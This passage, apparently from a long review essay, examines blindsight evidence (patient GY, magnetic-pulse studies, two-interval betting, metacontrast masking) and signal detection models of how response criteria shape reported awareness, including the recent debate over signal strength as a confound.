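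GY's bets in the blind field were not random either. Phillips notes that even Maniscalco and Lau thought his metacognitive sensitivity there was above chance, so he was probably more like Ben than Clara. This is awkward for anyone who holds both that metacognitive sensitivity is a sign of awareness and that GY was unaware.

Michel and Lau ask why caution or expectations would lower GY's reports of awareness but not his bets. Phillips can answer that equal accuracy does not imply equal experience. A colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop from its position, while a person who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. Similarly, GY's experience in the blind field might be good enough to bet on but too unlike sight for him to call it awareness. This would explain the equal bets, but not why he was worse at choosing which answers to bet on.

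Some evidence that Michel and Lau cite for another purpose helps Phillips here. In experiments with healthy people, a perceptual bias usually shifts confidence too, while a response bias, such as one caused by rewards, does not necessarily do so. GY's reports of awareness differed greatly between the two fields but his willingness to bet did not, which looks more like a response bias. The comparison is loose, though, because GY bet on the position of the bars, not on whether he had been aware of them.

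The equal bets are a problem for a different part of Phillips's account, his expectation that people who are conservative in what they say will also be conservative in what they do. Betting is voluntary and risks money, yet GY was apparently ready to bet on answers about things he had just denied being aware of. His high criterion for saying "aware" did not carry over to betting. It might still carry over to unprompted acts, such as reaching for a glass, since he placed his bets only after someone had made him answer.

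The scans are open to more than one interpretation. Stimuli in GY's sighted field produced more activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex than those in his blind field, even though they were fainter. Persaud, Davidson and colleagues suggest that this activity may reflect the better metacognition that comes with awareness. Phillips thinks it could equally reflect how GY set his criterion after perceiving the stimulus. Discover's writer also finds it unsurprising that the cortex responded less on the side where GY has lost V1.

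### Whether this could keep a patient from acting

Not knowing which guesses are good does GY little harm in a forced-choice experiment, because he can answer every time, bet on every answer, and win more than he loses. At home, though, he has to decide whether there is anything to respond to at that moment, and knowing that he is usually right when someone asks doesn't help him decide.

In the earlier example of reaching for an object that is there one time in 20, a patient who could not tell good readings from bad ones at all would never reach, even if he trusted his guesses completely in the laboratory.

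Partial knowledge is nearly as bad for reaching. Suppose that unprompted acts rely on the same evidence as bets, and that this evidence has a d′ of 0.75, half the 1.5 available in forced choice. The best criterion for reaching is then ln 19 / 0.75, or about 3.9, and the patient reaches for about one target in 5,000. With the full 1.5, he would reach for 11% of them. The loss is proportionally much smaller for an act such as a sidestep, where a mistake does a tenth as much harm as a correct act does good. He would then respond to 32% of targets with a d′ of 0.75, compared with 63% with the full 1.5.

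So this deficit alone could stop nearly all unprompted acts that take much effort or carry much risk, even without excessive caution or general distrust. But a glance takes little effort and risks little, so a patient with only this deficit should still glance towards the blind side fairly often. The deficit therefore doesn't explain why patients glance there so little.

The calculation assumes that betting on where some bars are and detecting that anything is there rely on the same evidence. They may not, but GY does seem to be poor at both tasks with still stimuli. His yes-no sensitivity was lower than predicted from his forced-choice sensitivity for still targets, but matched the prediction for moving ones. If his unprompted acts depend on the same evidence, he should act more often on moving things than on still things he can discriminate equally well.

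Michel and Lau think the deficit shows how little GY experiences. People can learn to use very unusual experiences, as when users of sensory substitution devices learn to "see" through sound or touch. GY still couldn't judge individual answers well after decades with his condition, so they infer that he doesn't have much experience to learn from. But this kind of learning needs feedback, and because GY can rely on his good side, he avoids most of the mistakes that could teach him. Extra noise between his answer and his bet would also limit him, however long he practised. Several weeks of betting, with the result announced after each bet, would be a better test than years of ordinary life.

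### Magnetic pulses to healthy brains

GY's brain had more than forty years to reorganise before the 2011 experiment. Researchers have therefore looked for accurate responses without awareness in healthy people, often by briefly disrupting the visual cortex with a magnetic coil. Several teams reported that people could locate or identify things that a pulse had kept them from seeing. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris tested whether a response criterion could explain these results in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* (2013).

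The experimenters flashed a faint grey bar, tilted left or right, and a tenth of a second later delivered the pulse to either the visual cortex or, as a control, the top of the head. A third of the trials had no bar. Ten people, including the three experimenters, said whether they had seen anything and then judged the tilt. In a second experiment, ten students said whether they had been aware of the *tilt*.

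| | Pulse to visual cortex | Pulse to top of head |
|---|---|---|
| Average d′, asked about anything | 0.71 | 1.47 |
| Correct tilt after "no" | 57% | 58% |
| Average d′, asked about tilt | 1.32 | 2.39 |
| Correct tilt after "no" | 63% | 75% |

The students judged the tilt better than chance on trials where they denied being aware of it, which is the usual sign of blindsight. But they did so after both kinds of pulse, including the one that left the visual cortex alone. A person with an intact brain and an ordinary criterion can therefore produce this sign. (In the first experiment, neither figure after "no" was significantly above 50%.)

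If the pulse had left an unconscious signal intact, sensitivity should have been higher for the forced judgment of tilt than for the yes-no answer. Instead, it was slightly lower in both experiments, and the site of the pulse did not significantly affect this difference. Lloyd and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a third experiment, where people showed with their hand how they would grasp the bar.

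The groups were small, and a "yes" about tilt is hard to check because the experimenters could verify only that a bar had been there. But the results differ from GY's with still targets, where forced choice did show an excess. Briefly disrupting V1 may not reproduce well the effects of having lost it for decades. If so, the excess in GY and in the monkeys may depend on how the brain changes after the injury.

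### Two intervals, one of them empty

Bets also depend on a criterion, because a person has to decide how sure they need to be to bet. In 2015, Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau designed a study that removed this decision. They were looking for *absolute* blindsight, in which people respond accurately with no awareness at all, rather than relative blindsight, in which awareness is only lower than accuracy would suggest.

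Each trial had two intervals. In one, a striped patch tilted left or right appeared briefly between masks of random coloured noise. The other contained only the masks, but the observers did not know this. They judged the tilt in both intervals and bet on the judgment they trusted more. Since they had to choose one of the two, how cautious they were would not affect their bets.

If seeing the patch feels just like seeing nothing, the observer has no reason to prefer either interval and should bet on the one with the patch half the time. An observer with absolute blindsight would therefore bet at chance but judge the tilt better than chance. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* gives reasons to expect such a gap, with awareness requiring a stronger stimulus than accurate responses do. Peters and Lau found no gap. As soon as people could judge the tilt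 better than chance, they also bet on the right interval better than chance. The same happened when, instead of betting, they chose the interval in which the patch was more visible.

Later experiments extended the result. Michel reports in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that Knotts, Lau and Peters compared several ways to hide a stimulus in 2018. One was continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye hide an image shown to the other. Each method affected tilt judgments and bets about equally, as ordinary masking did. A 2017 experiment by Peters and others used magnetic pulses and again found no absolute blindsight, but only about 5% of its trials were relevant, which Koenig and Ro judged too few to settle the question.

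### What the healthy observers were betting on

The observers may have bet on the interval in which something had appeared, without judging their own answers. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, points out that a bet on one of two intervals is a proper confidence judgment only if one interval contains a right answer and the other a wrong one. An empty interval had no tilt to judge, and Peters and Lau scored half the answers there as correct. If the observers did bet on where something had appeared, the experiment repeats an older finding that detecting a stimulus and identifying it rely on the same signal.

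Phillips agrees with Peters and Lau that there is no good evidence of unconscious perception here, but he doesn't think their experiment adds a new reason for doubt. He argues that the default explanation should be a single conscious signal, because this accounts for results on many tasks and is simpler than assuming two signals.

Michel draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. An observer might consciously see a greyish blob in one interval and bet on that interval, while an unconscious representation of the stripes guides the judgment of tilt. The bets would then be above chance, and Peters and Lau would miss the unconscious perception. Michel calls it the criterion content fallacy to treat evidence that people were conscious of something as evidence that they were conscious of the feature they were judging. He thinks this fallacy may routinely lead researchers to underestimate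 unconscious perception.

A simple model helps to separate bets on the tilt from bets on the blob. Suppose that left and right tilts push a reading in opposite directions from zero, that readings from an empty interval centre on zero, and that the observer bets on the interval whose reading is further from zero. An observer who judges 75% of the tilts correctly would then bet on the patch in only 57% of trials. They would do so in 62% of trials when their tilt judgment is right and 40% when it is wrong, because wrong judgments tend to come from weak readings. An observer who bets on a visible blob whatever its tilt would choose the patch more often as it got stronger, even after wrong judgments.

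Peters and Lau found that after wrong judgments, the share of bets placed on the patch stayed near 50% as accuracy rose. They took this as evidence that people were not merely detecting the patch. But in this model, the share does not stay at 50% when people bet on tilt alone either, though it could if they combined evidence of the patch's presence with evidence of its tilt. Phillips gives a similar explanation, in which a stronger patch attracts more bets but also leaves fewer errors, and these effects cancel. So Michel is probably right that the observers noticed more than the tilt. This does not show that they perceived the tilt unconsciously, because they could have been conscious of the blob and, dimly, of its stripes.

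The model also shows that absolute blindsight would be hard to find with this method. At 60% correct, a fully conscious observer who based bets only on tilt would bet on the patch on 51% of trials, and it would take about 10,000 trials to distinguish that from chance. Michel therefore proposes measuring how bets relate to accuracy when nothing hides the stimulus, then looking for conditions in which observers bet on the patch less often than that relation predicts. He takes the idea from Azzopardi and Cowey's comparison of GY's yes-no and forced-choice sensitivity. He would also make the empty interval more like the one with the patch, for instance in brightness, so that seeing a blob is less of a clue to which interval held the patch.

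Berger and Mylopoulos (2019) suggested instead that unconscious perception might give people a non-visual hunch that something was there, and that they might bet on the hunch or even mistake it for seeing. Phillips accepts that this is coherent but finds it needlessly complicated for healthy observers. It is more plausible for GY, who has described what he gets from the blind field as a "feeling". Betting cannot show whether a person had a hunch or a glimpse, because they could trust either enough to bet on it.

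The two-interval bet would still be useful with a patient, because it would show whether he can tell when his blind field has picked up a stimulus, regardless of how much he trusts that field in general. If GY bet on the interval with a stimulus as reliably in the blind field as in the sighted one, with accuracy equal in both, then not knowing when to act could not explain why he leaves the information unused. If he bet on it less reliably in the blind field, he would have a good reason not to act, even if he were more willing to take risks.

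## Masked shapes that are identified equally well but seen less often

GY's two half-fields differ in much more than what he reports, because one of them depends on a damaged hemisphere. In 2006, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham looked for a similar difference in healthy people, using the same part of the visual field throughout and changing only the timing of the display. Other teams had already tried to produce complete blindsight in healthy observers, but some of their results did not replicate, as Peters, Ro and Lau note in *Who's afraid of response bias?* (2016). Lau and Passingham aimed instead for relative blindsight, in which people are equally accurate in two conditions but report awareness less often in one.

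Equal accuracy matters because people usually perform better on things they see. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco, in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, give the example of a driver who misses a branch on a dark road until a friend in the car shouts. The friend was aware of the branch and the driver was not, but the friend was also better at detecting it. A difference between their brain scans might therefore reflect better detection rather than awareness. If they detected branches equally well and only the friend reported seeing them, better detection could not explain a difference between the scans.

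### Two delays on a U-shaped curve

On each trial, a white square or a white diamond (the same square turned by 45 degrees) flashed at the centre of a black screen. A mask followed, a larger white figure whose inner edge touched the outline of the shape without covering it. The observer said which shape had appeared, and then whether they had seen it or guessed.

Psychologists call this metacontrast masking. Its strength depends on the delay between the start of the shape and the start of the mask. According to *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception*, masking is strongest at delays of roughly 20 to 80 milliseconds and weak at zero or beyond 150. A graph of accuracy against delay is therefore U-shaped, so a short delay can give the same accuracy as a longer one.

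Lau and Passingham found that people identified masked shapes with very similar accuracy at delays of about 33 and 100 milliseconds. At the shorter delay, people were more likely to say that they had guessed. Bownds (2006) published extracts from Lau and Passingham's paper in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*.

In the brain scanner, the longer delay produced more activity only in the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper side of the frontal lobe. Activity in the parietal cortex did not differ significantly even when Lau and Passingham relaxed their statistical threshold. When they compared correct answers with incorrect ones, they found differences in large parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex. They suggested that some of the parietal activity that earlier studies had linked to consciousness reflected better performance. The later scan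 of GY is only partly consistent with this, because it also showed a difference in the parietal cortex.

### Four black triangles

*Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking* (Jannati and Di Lollo, 2012) replicated the effect in its first independent test, which repeated the experiment with 30 students and eight delays. Accuracy was about the same at delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but the students said "seen" significantly less often at 35.

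Jannati and Di Lollo doubted that this had anything to do with blindsight, because the display looks different at the two delays. The visual system merges brief flashes that follow each other closely, so at the shorter delay people see the shape and the mask as one white figure. The hole in the mask has to fit either a square or a diamond, so each shape leaves four small black triangles where the other's corners would be. An observer can work out the shape from these triangles. At the longer delay, the shape and the mask look separate, and the observer can judge the white shape itself.

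In 1968, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished criterion content from criterion level, which c measures. Lau and Passingham's observers may have kept the same criterion level at both delays but used different criterion content. Someone who notices four triangles and infers a square can truthfully deny having *seen* the square, even though they were conscious of everything they used to identify it.

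This does not fully explain why "seen" was rarer at the shorter delay, because people could also count seeing the triangles as seeing the shape. Jannati and Di Lollo suggest that the triangles were less noticeable than the shape and so left people less confident, but they call this speculative.

They tested the objection with a display in which merging gives no extra clue. The target was two columns of three dots, with one dot missing, and 22 new observers said whether the gap was on the left or the right. The mask was more columns of dots on either side. Accuracy was equal at delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and also at delays of 56 and 112 milliseconds. Within each pair of delays, people also said "seen" about equally often.

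This result is weaker evidence than the first experiment. A test with 22 people would miss an effect of the original size about three times in ten. Dots also differ from shapes in ways other than criterion content. But the result shows that metacontrast masking with equal accuracy is not enough to produce the effect reliably.

A third experiment changed one phrase in the instructions. Eleven people were told to press "seen" if they *thought* they saw the target, whereas the earlier group was told to press it if they *actually* saw it. The new group pressed "seen" much more often but was no more accurate, and how often they pressed it no longer varied significantly with the delay. Healthy people therefore acknowledge seeing something more often when the question sets a lower standard, as GY and EY do.

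Later work makes it unlikely that the triangles explain the whole effect. In *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness*, Maniscalco and Lau (2016) again found that metacontrast masking could change reports of visibility without a matching change in accuracy. Peters and colleagues report that Maniscalco and others also obtained the effect using stimuli with better-matched criterion content and d′ as the measure of performance. These replications come from Lau and researchers close to him. Peters and colleagues concede that the effect is small, that the original experiment did not monitor its timing carefully, and that Lau's laboratory has since switched to other methods.

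### Moving the line between "seen" and "unseen"

Tarryn Balsdon and Paul Azzopardi raised a different objection in 2015. Their observers named the shape and then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. When Balsdon and Azzopardi counted ratings of 3 and 4 as "seen", they found relative blindsight between the two easiest delays. The effect disappeared when they counted every rating above 1 as "seen", when they measured performance with a true two-alternative task, and when they used bias-free measures for both performance and awareness. They concluded that relative blindsight in healthy people is only variation in response bias.

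Peters and colleagues answer the point about ratings with an analogy. Suppose people in the United States weigh more on average than people in Hong Kong. If "overweight" means over 200 pounds, the share of people who are overweight differs between the two places. If it means over 50 pounds, nearly everyone in both places is overweight and that difference vanishes, although the average weights still differ.

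The analogy is sound. Suppose that visibility is 0.4 standard deviations higher on average at the longer delay. Someone with a middling criterion might say "seen" on 50% of trials at the shorter delay and 66% at the longer one. If the criterion is two standard deviations lower, the figures are 98% and 99%, and a small experiment would find no difference. To check whether this happened, the experimenter can convert each percentage to a position on the bell curve with z, as in the calculation of d′. If the effect is hidden only because the percentages are near 100, the gap between the delays should stay near 0.4 wherever the ratings are divided into "seen" and "unseen".

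The complaint about performance was that naming a square or a diamond is not a true two-alternative task, because only one of the two appears on each trial. A person who tends to say "square" will therefore lose some accuracy, and two delays could seem equally difficult when they are not. Peters and colleagues think such a bias is unlikely, since the shapes are equally bright and neither answer is a natural default. A bias would also have to be fairly large to matter. For someone who is 76% correct without bias, a shift of half a standard deviation towards "square" reduces accuracy only to 73%.

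The analogy with body weight does not address the bias-free measure of awareness, which is the hardest part of the dispute. Signal detection theory can explain how such a measure might show no difference between delays even though people report seeing more at one of them.

### How accuracy can stay equal while "seen" changes

Suppose each display produces some evidence for a square and some for a diamond. The observer names the shape with more evidence, and says "seen" if the evidence for either shape exceeds 1.5 units. At the shorter delay, the correct shape adds 1 unit of evidence, and the noise in each kind of evidence has a standard deviation of 1 unit. At the longer delay, the correct shape adds 1.5 units, and the standard deviation is also 1.5 units.

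| | Shorter delay | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence added by the correct shape | 1 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 1.5 |
| Correct shape | 76% | 76% |
| "Seen" when there is a shape | 35% | 58% |
| "Seen" when there is no shape | 13% | 29% |

Accuracy is the same at both delays because the signal and the noise grow in proportion. But more readings exceed the fixed criterion at the longer delay, so this observer shows relative blindsight with only one signal and no change in the criterion or its content.

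In this example, each reading at the longer delay is 1.5 times the corresponding reading at the shorter delay. This scaling does not change the order of the readings, so a bias-free measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones gives the same result for both delays. That measure would show no relative blindsight, even though the observer says "seen" 23 percentage points more often at the longer delay.

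The bias-free measure may have removed a nuisance or the effect itself, depending on what the observer experiences. If experience becomes more vivid as activity rises, the shape looks clearer at the longer delay. If experience depends on how far the signal stands out from its noise, the shape looks the same at both delays and the observer has failed to adjust the criterion. Peters and colleagues argue that a shift in criterion can be a perceptual phenomenon, and that researchers who remove it may discard what they wanted to study. They are right that a bias-free measure cannot show that experience stayed the same, although a change in the rate of "seen" responses cannot show that it differed either.

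They also point out that the two delays alternated at random within a session, so an observer's general caution cannot explain the difference. This is true, but observers could still apply a stricter standard to one kind of display, since they see a merged figure at the shorter delay and two figures in succession at the longer one.

Trials with no shape would help here. In the example, the longer delay produces more false reports of seeing on these trials, which might suggest stronger noise or a more lenient criterion. Jannati and Di Lollo's repetition of the original procedure showed a square or diamond on every trial, so it could not measure false reports.

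Brain scans have the same problem. Jannati and Di Lollo note that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also takes part in perceptual decisions, so its activity at the longer delay could reflect a stronger signal for the decision. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt this region at a single delay of 100 milliseconds. The pulses impaired reports of awareness but not accuracy. Triangles cannot explain this result because the delay stayed the same, but Jannati and Di Lollo point out that the pulses may have interfered with the decision about what to report.

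Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025) show that a criterion can distort measures of how well brain activity reveals a stimulus that people call unseen. According to Liu, in *Consciousness*, a conservative bias significantly inflated the result when people were sensitive to the stimulus. We would expect this from signal detection theory. For an observer with a d′ of 3 and a neutral criterion, readings from unseen targets average 1.2 standard deviations above readings from blanks that the observer also denies seeing. With a criterion of 2, the gap is 2.5, because many strong signals now count as unseen. A scan could therefore find plenty of information about "unseen" stimuli merely because the person was cautious.

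In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips imagines a future in which everyone measures both accuracy and awareness and includes enough blank trials. He expects the disagreement to continue even then, because researchers also need a theory of how sensitivity and bias relate to experience. The example with two delays supports him, because both interpretations predict every figure in the table.

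### What equal accuracy leaves unequal

Matching people's performance on one task does not make their visual processing the same. Two drivers may stop at the same traffic light, for example, because one sees its colour and the other its position. Similarly, an observer can identify the triangles correctly 75% of the time at both delays but use different information at each.

Equal accuracy for shape is also weak evidence of equal accuracy for other features. *Roles of contour and surface processing* reports that the delay at which masking is strongest depends on the criterion content. If the bottom of the U moves when people judge a different attribute, two delays that make shape equally hard to identify will usually not make that attribute equally hard to judge. The longer delay might therefore give better information about brightness or about whether anything appeared, and people may reasonably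 use that information when they decide whether they saw something.

The patient SL often glimpsed stimuli whose orientation she could barely judge, which shows how large such a gap can be. If she had been matched on orientation alone with a person who saw nothing, the two would have seemed equal.

Experimenters could respond by matching performance on several tasks at once. If people detect a stimulus, name its shape and judge its brightness equally well in two conditions, there are fewer ordinary explanations for a difference in reported awareness. But if being conscious of something partly consists in being able to do these things, each extra match removes some of what the experimenter wants to study.

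### Strong signals and useless ones

This worry is central to a dispute that began in January 2026, when Michel published a paper arguing that most experiments on the functions of consciousness compare strong signals with weak ones. According to Grilo's summary, Michel defines signal strength as how easily a person can discriminate a feature. This differs from physical intensity, because attention can make a feature easier to discriminate without changing the stimulus.

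In one of Michel's examples, people learn that a tone predicts a later event even though a silent gap separates the two. Distraction disrupts this learning but not learning without a gap, so many researchers inferred that learning across a gap requires consciousness of the connection. But distracted people fail to learn even when they have been told about the connection, and the learning can occur in sleep and under anaesthesia. According to Michel, distraction weakens the signal from the tone, and bridging a gap takes a stronger signal.

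Michel also discusses a 2021 study in which Ben-Haim and colleagues found that a cue lasting 250 milliseconds sped up the eye movements of people and rhesus monkeys, while a cue lasting 33 milliseconds slowed them. They took the contrast as evidence that monkeys have conscious vision. Michel objects that the briefer cue may have been too weak for anyone to learn what it predicted. People succeeded with the brief cue too when the experimenters explained the rule to them, but Michel suggests that the explanation made them more alert and so strengthened the signal.

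Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, finds much of this convincing but rejects the inference that signal strength must be held constant because it differs. An analogy against that inference, which Michel and Lau both discuss, is a study of whether height helps people play basketball. Such a study should not hold bone length constant, because long bones are most of what makes a person tall. Michel and Lau reply that consciousness and signal strength can vary independently, as in blindsight, so consciousness cannot be related to signal strength as height is to bone length.

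But height can also change while bone length stays the same. People are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night, because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. A researcher who compared the same players in the morning and the evening would probably conclude that height hardly matters. So showing that two things can vary separately does not show that one of them is a confound.

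Schwitzgebel gives global workspace theory as a case where matching accuracy might remove too much. On this theory, a person is conscious of something when it is widely available for uses such as speech, memory and planning. If judging a feature is one of those uses, matching accuracy removes part of the difference in consciousness. Matched experiments would then not be fair evidence against the theory, because the method works only if the theory is false.

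Michel replied in the comments by describing an experiment that nobody would accept, in which people close their eyes in the "unconscious" condition. Consciousness would then seem necessary for everything vision does. He thinks heavy masking often comes close to this, and that the unconscious condition should at least contain a usable signal. He also argues that workspace theorists cannot claim that all discrimination depends on the workspace, because that would rule out unconscious discrimination. They could say that the workspace improves discrimination, but differences in the signal that arise before it reaches the workspace would still be a confound.

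The disagreement about matching depends on the order of causes. Schwitzgebel compares matching to studying how education affects income by comparing only people with the same job. If education raises income by leading to better jobs, the study will miss most of the effect. Matching would likewise hide the effect of consciousness if consciousness made things easier to discriminate and this in turn made action possible. But if a strong signal produces consciousness, and consciousness then makes action possible, matching the signals would not hide the effect as long as some difference in awareness remained. The difference left to study would only be smaller.

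When awareness differs only slightly between two delays, its effect on action is hard to detect. Suppose people report seeing a shape on 50% of trials at one delay and 65% at another, and awareness doubles the chance of some action from 20% to 40%. They would then act on 30% of trials at the first delay and 33% at the second. An experimenter would need nearly 4,000 trials at each delay to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Finding no effect in a small matched experiment is therefore only weak evidence about what consciousness does.

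Lau replies to the analogy that the gap in blindsight is not comparable to a centimetre of height, because patients can be 80% to 90% correct while they deny seeing. Michel adds that DB was sometimes more accurate where he reported no awareness than where he reported some. Michel also cites evidence from healthy people. When their visual cortex is more excitable just before a stimulus, they report seeing more and feel more confident, but they also report more things that are not there, and they discriminate no better.

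These are large differences between accuracy and reports. They are differences between accuracy and consciousness only if the reports are right, and Phillips denies that they are right in blindsight. The excitable cortex result, a change in c with no change in d′, raises the same question as the masked shapes. The answer matters for Michel's stronger claim, that signal strength is always a confound, but not for his minimum demand. Lau accepts that Phillips is basically right for people who use "consciousness" to mean basic perceptual ability, but he thinks those people have changed the subject.

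Another commenter argued that Michel's title claims too much, because he shows only that the evidence for various functions of consciousness is poor, not that consciousness lacks them. Michel called the point fair but said he had gone further in some cases, by showing that a function survives without consciousness when the signal is strong enough.

### From masked shapes to patients

If relative blindsight in healthy people is real, reported awareness can fall without brain damage or any loss of accuracy on the task. An injury to V1 could then exaggerate something that already happens in an ordinary visual system. This would make GY's pattern less mysterious, but it would not favour either explanation, because each can account for the healthy observers in its own way.

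The difference with masked shapes is also much smaller than the difference between GY's two fields. A shift along the scale of evidence would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations to fully explain why GY reported awareness 43% of the time in one field and 3% in the other. A change from 50% to 65% "seen" would need a shift of only 0.4. Healthy observers also say "seen" on many trials at the shorter delay, so none of them resembles a patient who denies seeing nearly everything.

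Lau and Passingham's observers answered two questions after every shape, so the experiment does not directly test why patients do not act unprompted. But the uncued test that would compare a patient's two fields could also compare two delays in healthy people, provided they detected and named the shapes equally well at both. If they still pressed a key less often at the delay where they report seeing less, they too would be failing to act on information they could use.

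## A model in which the criterion was never reset after the injury

In 2012, Yoshiaki Ko and Hakwan Lau proposed that GY's criterion may have suited the strong signals he received before his accident and never adjusted to the weak ones he has received since. Boredom, researchers' expectations and the oddness of blind-field vision could each make GY reluctant to say that he sees something, but this explanation doesn't require any reluctance.

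Ko and Lau propose a model in which four features of blindsight all arise because the brain fails to update what it has learned about its own visual activity. Patients are unusually conservative when detecting a target. They have little confidence in their answers when discriminating between stimuli, and their confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. Their yes-no sensitivity is also lower than their forced-choice performance predicts.

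The evidence for these features is uneven. Low confidence fits GY's bets in 2007 but not those in 2011, and Phillips thinks there is no secure evidence for poor metacognitive sensitivity.

### An old criterion on new curves

To tell a target from a blank, the brain needs to estimate how much activity each usually produces and how much that activity varies. It can learn this from experience and place the criterion between the two distributions of activity.

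Suppose that before the injury a target adds 4 units of activity, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit. A neutral criterion lies halfway between the peaks, at 2 units, and the person says "yes" to 98% of targets and 2% of blanks. After the injury, a target adds only 1.5 units. The halfway point is now 0.75 units, but the criterion stays at 2, so the person says "yes" to only 31% of targets. If asked which of two intervals contained the target, the person would still choose correctly 86% of the time.

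If the noise stays the same, a neutral criterion that does not move becomes conservative by half the sensitivity lost:

c = (old d′ − new d′) / 2

GY's criterion of 1.87, with a d′ of about 1, would follow if his d′ before the injury was about 4.7. That value is plausible for a healthy person looking at a clearly visible spot, because it means errors on fewer than 1% of trials. An ordinary criterion can therefore become as extreme as GY's without any change in his motives.

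His answers would also look like those of someone who dislikes false alarms. The injury in this example does not affect the curve for blanks, so an unchanged criterion produces the same false-alarm rate as before. His confidence would similarly be low if he still felt sure only about very strong readings, because he now rarely gets one.

### A weaker signal or more noise

Phillips objects that this explanation depends on a questionable distinction between losing signal and gaining noise. The table shows why the distinction matters by comparing three kinds of injury that reduce d′ to the same value, with the criterion still at 2 units in each row.

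| | Target adds | Standard deviation of noise | d′ | "Yes" to targets | "Yes" to blanks | Correct with two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 4 | 1 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 99.8% |
| Signal shrinks | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 31% | 2% | 86% |
| Noise grows | 4 | 2.67 | 1.5 | 77% | 23% | 86% |
| Both shrink | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.003% | 86% |

If the injury only added noise, the old criterion would still be neutral and the patient would not seem blind. But Phillips points out that people may make these decisions on a scale that represents something like how likely a target is, given the reading, rather than raw activity. On such a scale only d′ matters, and the three injuries would have the same effect.

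This is true if the brain works out the likelihoods correctly after the injury, which Ko and Lau deny. After the signal has shrunk, a typical target gives a reading of 1.5 units. With the new curves, that reading is about three times more likely to come from a target than from a blank, but with the old curves it is about seven times more likely to come from a blank. A brain that still relied on the old curves would treat a typical target as good evidence that nothing was there. It could still choose between two intervals, because a stronger reading would still count as better evidence of a target than a weaker one. Michel and Lau similarly say that even high levels of sensory activity might count as no evidence of a stimulus in a damaged system.

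The last row of the table is the most useful for explaining GY. When he was equally accurate in both fields, he reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind one. Suppose he used a single criterion for both fields, his sensitivity was the same for reporting awareness as for judging the bars, and the injury had shrunk both signal and noise on the blind side. To produce both percentages, activity on the blind side would have to be slightly less than half as strong as on the sighted side. He should then report awareness on about 6% of blank trials in the sighted field and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 in the blind field, which an experimenter could check.

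Michel and Lau cite evidence that healthy people find it hard to keep separate criteria for different places, so a single criterion is plausible. If GY can't keep two criteria either, the criterion for his good side may still apply to both sides, which would make him very conservative on the blind side.

### Why a sudden loss is harder to learn from

GY has had decades to adjust, so the model also has to explain why his criterion has not improved. In Ko and Lau's simulation, the observer updates the criterion with a simple learning rule. According to Phillips, this rule settles on the best criterion after a gradual loss of sensitivity, but after a dramatic loss the criterion keeps fluctuating. The fluctuation lowers yes-no sensitivity but not forced-choice sensitivity, so the simulation reproduces the excess of forced-choice over yes-no sensitivity that Azzopardi and Cowey found for still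 targets.

A simplified example suggests why the speed of the loss might matter. Suppose that people learn what targets are like mostly from the ones they notice, and that a target is present one time in 20. Before the injury, about 31% of the readings above the criterion are false alarms. If the signal shrinks only from 4 units to 3.5, that share rises to 32%, so the person still notices most targets and can learn that they have become weaker. If the signal suddenly falls to 1.5, the share rises to 58%, so most of what the person notices is noise. The person also notices fewer targets, so each one has more influence on the estimate.

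Phillips accepts that the simulation shows criterion learning *could* produce the pattern, but objects that Ko and Lau need to justify their learning rule and consider what other kinds of learning would do. He also worries that the results depend heavily on a workaround they used when the model's criterion became infinite or undefined. The usual formula for c has the same problem, because z is infinite for someone who has never said "yes". Experimenters can replace a rate of zero with a small number, but if the simulated criterion jumps mainly because of such a replacement, we can learn little about GY from the jumps.

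With or without the workaround, the model predicts that someone who lost V1 slowly, for instance to a slow-growing tumour, should deny fewer stimuli than a patient with a sudden injury and the same forced-choice accuracy. Results from monkeys already pose some difficulty for the simple version of the model, in which the criterion stays fixed. The two monkeys that Sepe and colleagues tested within a month of surgery moved their eyes on blank trials more often than they had before surgery, whereas a fixed criterion predicts no change. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys were not conservative either, though they showed the forced-choice excess. They may have moved the criterion to a sensible average position but been unable to keep it there.

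In *A decision-congruent heuristic gives superior metacognitive sensitivity under realistic variance assumptions* (2020), Miyoshi and Lau suggested a different source for the excess. As Phillips describes their idea, some of the noise is the same in both intervals of a forced-choice trial. This shared noise cancels out when a person compares the two readings, but it remains in a yes-no task because there is only one reading. If the shared noise has a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1.5 falls to about 1.06 in the yes-no task, as it does with criterion jitter of that size.

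Wixted and colleagues used shared noise to explain police line-ups, where all the faces resemble one another by design. Phillips sees no comparable reason for the noise in two intervals to match in blindsight. Slow changes in the visual system's excitability could be one, since they might outlast a trial, but healthy people have such changes too, so to explain blindsight they would have to be much larger, relative to the signal, in the blind field.

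Artificial neural networks give some support to Ko and Lau's general idea, even without a learning rule designed for the purpose. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify images, such as handwritten digits, and to predict whether each classification was correct. They imitated damage to V1 by multiplying the activity in a network's first layer by 0.01. The network could still tell the images apart well, but its confidence no longer separated correct answers from errors (meta-d′ was about zero).

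Webb and colleagues' undamaged networks were also more confident when signal and noise grew together, even though accuracy stayed the same. They traced this to training on images that varied in contrast, and argue that it is a rational way to judge such images. If human confidence works like this, weaker activity in the blind field could lower confidence without reducing accuracy. But the damaged network was worse at judging its answers than GY, whose bets in the blind field were probably better than chance. To resemble him, a network would also have to remain poor at judging its answers after much further learning.

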